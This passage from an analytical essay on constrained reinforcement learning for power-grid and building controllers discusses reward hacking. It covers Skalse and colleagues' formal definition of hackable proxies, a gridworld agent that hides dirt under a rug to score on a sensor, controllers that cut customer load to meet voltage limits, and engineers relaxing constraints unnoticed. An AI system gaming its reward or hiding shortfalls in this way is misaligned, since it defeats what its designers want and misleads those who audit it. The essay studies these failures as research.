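The robot trained with this remedy broke no hard constraints, and it spent as little as a tenth as much time violating soft ones as a robot trained without constraints. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the positive rewards from the rest of the method, so the argument for them is mainly algebraic.

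Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also note that δ depends only on the worst violation at each step, after scaling each constraint by its largest recent violation. On a feeder, once one bus is far outside its voltage band, the voltages at other buses could drop almost as far without reducing the reward further. The researchers call the method's soft constraints "strong behavioural preferences" and expect some violations to remain.

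### Moving the harm elsewhere

A controller can bring a low voltage back into the allowed range by disconnecting more customers, as Vu and colleagues' constrained load-shedding controller may have done.

The distribution task in *PowerZooJax* could have a similar gap. The controllers can curtail or shift some of the load. The reward is minus the power lost in the network, and the violation cost counts buses with voltages outside the allowed band. Neither formula penalizes curtailment, which usually reduces losses and raises low voltages. The task therefore has to prevent excessive curtailment another way, such as by limiting the actions.

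Including the other quantity in the reward does not fully solve the problem, because everything in the reward counts for less relative to the constraint as the multiplier rises. The reward in *Optimizing Energy Management of Smart Grid using Reinforcement Learning* counts curtailed renewable energy as a loss and applies a fixed weight to violations of line and voltage limits. Suppose a designer replaces that weight with a learned multiplier, and that removing the last 0.01 units of overload requires curtailing 10 units of renewable energy. The controller curtails the energy once the multiplier exceeds 1,000. If the budget is zero, the multiplier will eventually exceed 1,000 unless it is capped, even if the operator would rather accept the small overload.

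A second constraint can protect a quantity that the first does not cover. In buildings, a controller that has to keep rooms within a temperature band can save energy by bringing in less fresh air. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes a design that takes indoor air quality out of the reward and enforces a ventilation requirement outside the learning controller. The building then gets the required ventilation whatever policy the controller learns. Humidity, noise and fan wear would each need a separate limit, and the designer has to think of each one in advance.

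### What an unhackable proxy would require

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal account of when a reward is open to gaming. They compare a proxy reward, which the agent maximizes, with the true reward, which measures what the designer wants. The proxy is unhackable if increasing its expected return can never decrease the expected true return. It is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

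J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Their example is a robot that chooses which of three equally important rooms to clean, and the same reasoning applies to a controller that chooses which of three equally important buses to keep within the voltage band. If the proxy counts only the first two buses and the controller either always supports a bus or never does, the proxy is unhackable. It may rank a better policy equal to a worse one, but never below it. If the proxy counts only the first bus, it is hackable, because it ranks supporting that bus alone above supporting the other two.

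Even the two-bus proxy becomes hackable if the controller can support a bus on only some days. A policy that supports only the first bus, on 60% of days, has a proxy score of 0.6 and a true score of 0.6. A policy that supports the first bus on 50% of days and the third every day has a lower proxy score (0.5) but a higher true score (1.5).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the agent can use any mixture of actions in each state, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. Otherwise, some small change in behaviour raises one expected return and lowers the other, because both are weighted sums of visit frequencies, the same property that closes the duality gap. The result still holds if the agent only considers policies that score close to the best on the proxy,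 or only nearly deterministic ones.

For a fixed multiplier λ, the Lagrangian reward r − λc is a proxy of this kind. Suppose the true reward is r − 5c − 5u, where c is the excess at metered buses and u is the excess at unmetered ones. If u is always zero, λ = 5 makes the proxy identical to the true reward, so a multiplier that settles at 5 has corrected the penalty weight. If u can vary independently, no λ makes the proxy rank policies the same way as the true reward, because λ changes only the weight on c.

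The theorem doesn't apply directly to a constraint, which separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones instead of scoring them. Skalse and colleagues list constrained reinforcement learning among possible alternatives to maximizing a reward, but they don't analyse it. The theorem does apply to r among the policies that satisfy the constraint, because the algorithm still maximizes r within that group, and small changes to a policy that meets the budget with some margin also comply. If r and the true reward rank the compliant policies differently, maximizing r can reduce the true reward without breaking the constraint.

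Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict, since it counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never find any of the policies that reveal the problem. They cite an empirical study in which optimizing deliberately imperfect proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Dharna, Lu and colleagues describe 26 cases of unexpected behaviour by learning systems. Some of these systems exploited poorly specified rewards or broke constraints that the designers had assumed would hold. The researchers chose the cases for being surprising, so the collection shows that gaming happens but not how often.

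### A controlled test in a gridworld

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tested a remedy in a setting where the gap between proxy and true reward is known exactly. The agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin one piece at a time or cover dirt with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts cells that look clean. The true reward counts pieces delivered to the bin.

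An agent trained on the proxy alone covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none, so its true reward was 0 out of a possible 4. Osei trained a second agent with a violation cost of 1 each time it covered dirt, and 1 more if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. This agent covered nothing and delivered two pieces, for a true reward of 2. Both agents ended with the same sensor score, 23.

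In this gridworld, the violation cost measures the gap exactly. Every piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has been delivered, covered or picked up and kept. Over an episode,

gain in proxy reward = true reward + violation cost

The agent's score, leaving aside discounting and a bonus that guides exploration, is therefore

proxy − w·cost = true − (w − 1)·cost

With a weight of 1, the agent would maximize the true reward. Osei used a weight of 2, which subtracts a further 1 from the true reward for each piece covered or kept. The experiment therefore shows that a large enough weight removes the incentive to cover dirt when the violation cost is perfect, but not what happens when the cost has a gap, such as a second kind of rug that it doesn't count.

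Osei's method is a reward penalty, although Osei calls it constrained. The weight stays at 2.0 throughout training, and there is no budget, so the experiment doesn't test whether a learned multiplier would do better. Osei also derives a guarantee from the identity but doesn't test it. If something kept the violation cost of every episode at or below K, the true reward could never be more than K below the gain in proxy reward.

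The results come from a single layout, and half of each training batch for the second agent was demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version of the method, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the first agent. The penalty alone was apparently not enough for the agent to learn to deliver dirt. If the first agent had no demonstrations, which seems likely, the comparison can't separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of the penalty.

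Some of the reported figures also conflict. Osei writes that the second agent's final policy abandoned no dirt, but lists a violation cost of 1 for it. Since the agent covered nothing, it must have ended the episode still carrying a piece. Discounting may have contributed to this, because picking up a piece 20 steps before the end adds 1 to the score immediately, while the penalty of 2 at the end is discounted to about 0.72 at a discount factor of 0.95. The first agent's starting and final sensor scores of 20 and 23 imply a gain of 3, but Osei's check of the identity lists a gain of 2.

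None of the grid, building and power-plant comparisons in the preceding sections tests a deliberately incomplete violation cost. Qu and colleagues came closest by varying the voltage cost, but every version covered all the buses.

A researcher could easily test this directly in a grid simulator by leaving one bus out of the violation cost, training controllers with a multiplier and with several penalty weights, and then measuring the voltage at the omitted bus. If the feeder example above is typical, violations there would increase with the multiplier or penalty weight.

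### Whether a stated limit is easier to audit

Ramirez and colleagues argue that constraints also make it harder for people to relax a requirement without anyone noticing. A constraint sets a limit, such as 27 °C, and an auditor can check whether the system meets it. Raising the limit to 28 °C is a visible change to the specification. With a reward penalty, an engineer can get the same result by lowering a weight, which looks like routine tuning. In their example, the developers of a classifier that has to treat groups equally could lower the weight on fairness to gain accuracy, then report only the accuracy.

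Common practice in building control supports part of this argument. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review that covered 79 reinforcement learning studies and found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial and error. If researchers normally choose weights this way, a reader can't tell whether a low weight reflects the operator's priorities or an attempt to improve the energy figures.

But engineers can loosen a constraint just as quietly. They can lower the multiplier's cap until it no longer enforces the budget, while leaving the budget in the specification unchanged. They can also redefine the violation cost. Suppose a hall has ten temperature sensors, with one reading 30 °C and nine reading 26 °C. A cost based on the hottest sensor records an excess of 3 degrees over a 27 °C ceiling, while a cost based on the average, 26.4 °C, records none. A report could describe either version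 as "27 °C, zero violations allowed".

The details easily become unclear in published studies, even when nobody intends to hide anything. RL2Grid, for example, gives conflicting budgets. In the study of multiplier networks for robots, the researchers disclosed a relaxed limit of 0.1, but a reader who saw only the formal problem would think the limit was zero.

Ramirez and colleagues' argument is also weaker for infrastructure than for the classifiers they discuss. They accept that an auditor can measure how far a penalty-trained system breaks a limit, but object that there is no stated level to compare the measurement with. A power company usually has one, because a standard such as EN 50160 sets the permitted voltages regardless of how the controller was trained. An auditor can apply that standard to both penalty-trained and constrained controllers, using meters that did not supply the training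 signal. These meters would also detect a low voltage at a bus that the violation cost left out.
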